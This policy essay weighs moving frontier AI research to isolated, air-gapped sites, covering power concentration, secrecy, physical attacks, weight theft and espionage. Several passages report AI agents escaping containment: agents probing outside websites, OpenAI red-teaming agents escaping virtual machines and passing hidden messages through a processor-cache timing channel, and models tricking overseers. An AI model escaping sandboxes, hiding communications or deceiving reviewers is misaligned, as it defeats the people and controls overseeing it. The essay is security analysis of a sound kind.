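A laboratory with a legal monopoly on the most capable AI would give great power to whoever controls it. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues warn against creating regulatory mechanisms that people could misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies. The warning applies at least as strongly to a single laboratory.

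Hausenloy and colleagues reply that a handful of companies already dominates the field, and that a treaty would give other countries a say. They are right about the companies' current dominance, but a treaty can break down, and a host country the size of Singapore could do little to stop a great power from taking over the site. Under a national programme, other countries would have no say, and they might respond by speeding up their own programmes or sabotaging the American one.

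Secrecy could also keep the public from learning about safety problems. Fist and colleagues write that companies already hold much of the best information about automated AI research and have no duty to disclose the vast majority of it. What the public does learn often comes from employees. In November 2026, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that they feared executives would put profit before safety, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. Under MAGIC's rules, a scientist who gave a reporter classified details of the same problem could go to prison.

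Sealing a site would also remove the chance for outsiders to discover failures by accident. Hugging Face noticed the July attack before OpenAI understood it, and Epoch AI caught the agents probing its website in October, because the agents had reached them. If agents at a closed site took over half its servers but never got out, people outside would be safer that day but would not learn that the controls had failed.

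Supporters can answer that outsiders with security clearances could work inside an isolated site. Tsipursky's *AI Infrastructure Needs Authority Budgets Before Agents Get the Keys* describes the evaluators Anthropic has promised as having "ongoing, employee-like access" and the job of reporting incidents. Legislators could extend this arrangement to a secret site. Fist and colleagues point to the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026 that would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and send the Commerce Department confidential assessments of their internal models. Employees of US intelligence agencies can already take complaints to an inspector general or to Congress.

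These channels could work, but they only reach officials. If the government were running the programme and wanted to hurry, an evaluator whose clearance it could cancel would be a weak check. A law could fix part of this by protecting the evaluator's access and requiring a public count of escapes and near misses. Such a count needn't reveal how the models or the defences work.

### Whether the isolation would hold

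Concentrating AI research at one site makes that site a tempting target. Ma (2026), in *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war*, reports a retired general's view that a shortage of computing power would be "catastrophic". According to Long Live AI's *AI GOT PHYSICAL*, Iran's Revolutionary Guards have published a video threatening the planned Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi, with satellite pictures of the site. The drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in March show that such threats can be credible.

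Spreading the work over several sites helps against bombs and hurts against thieves. Suppose each of n sites holds the full weights, and that in any year a thief has a chance p of succeeding at each site and an attacker a chance q of destroying it. If the sites' fates are independent:

P(weights stolen) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

P(every site destroyed) = qⁿ

If each site has a 2% chance of being lost and a 2% chance of theft, using five sites instead of one cuts the chance of losing them all to about one in 300 million, but raises the chance of at least one theft to 9.6%. The one in 300 million figure is far too optimistic for a war, when the losses would not be independent. A sensible compromise is to train at one site and keep encrypted copies of the weights offline elsewhere, with the keys in a third place. The weights would then survive an attack that stopped work at the training site.

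Ideas are harder to contain. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed the Manhattan Project's vetting and lived behind the fence at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied it. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the project as proof that a large organisation can keep a secret, since it employed about 130,000 people at its peak and hid its purpose from 1942 to 1946, but it hid that purpose from the American public, not from the Soviet Union.

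Los Alamos also shows why compartments are hard to maintain. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, persuaded the army to let scientists from different groups discuss their work at regular meetings, because he thought they would solve problems faster. They probably did, but the meetings also gave Fuchs a wider view of the project. An AI laboratory that needs its researchers to combine ideas would face the same choice between faster research and tighter secrecy.

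MAGIC's other protection, the ban on similar work after leaving, would be hard to enforce in California, where courts generally refuse to uphold such agreements. A treaty might override that, but isolation can still only delay the spread of ideas.

The remaining concern is that an air gap doesn't stop a model from influencing the people who read its output. One researcher told Axios that models much smarter than their makers "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and that many current safeguards would then stop working. A closed site gives staff time to check a model's output before anyone acts on it, but it doesn't ensure that they check it well.

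### The middle course

OpenAI's October 2026 arrangement, which keeps the models offline and the researchers connected, avoids most of these drawbacks. The company had leaned toward this approach for some time. In *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, it called "airgap" an "underspecified term" and preferred flexible isolation that lets AI systems work offline. The political objections hardly apply either, because the arrangement doesn't change the company's ownership or its employees' contact with outsiders.

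The case for moving research to isolated sites is weaker on whether the boundary holds. Researchers' remote connections still cross it, so a stolen staff account or a flaw in a login service remains a possible way in or out. OpenAI's own red-teaming agents escaped virtual machines. They also found a way to pass messages by changing data in a processor's cache, a small, fast memory, and timing how long the data took to load, according to Engadget. An air gap wouldn't have prevented either, since both happened inside the cluster, but it would have removed the network connections that an escaped agent could try next.

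Some research could move to isolated sites while the rest stays where it is. Isolation has the fewest drawbacks for work that needs few people and little outside data. In the MIT report *Securing Intelligence*, Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) argue for air-gapped systems where organisations would otherwise send sensitive information to a cloud model. Using a finished model in this way doesn't require a large research staff, and RAND thinks a highly secure centre for running such models is already possible.

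Within AI research, tests of dangerous skills are the best candidates for moving to isolated sites. Many need only fictional targets on a closed network, and Ji's travelling engineers could staff them. Some tests need the live internet, as the UK AI Security Institute argues, and would have to stay elsewhere under tighter limits. A company could move the rest to a closed site now, at a small fraction of the cost Adler describes, and learn how much isolation slows its researchers before deciding whether to move training too.
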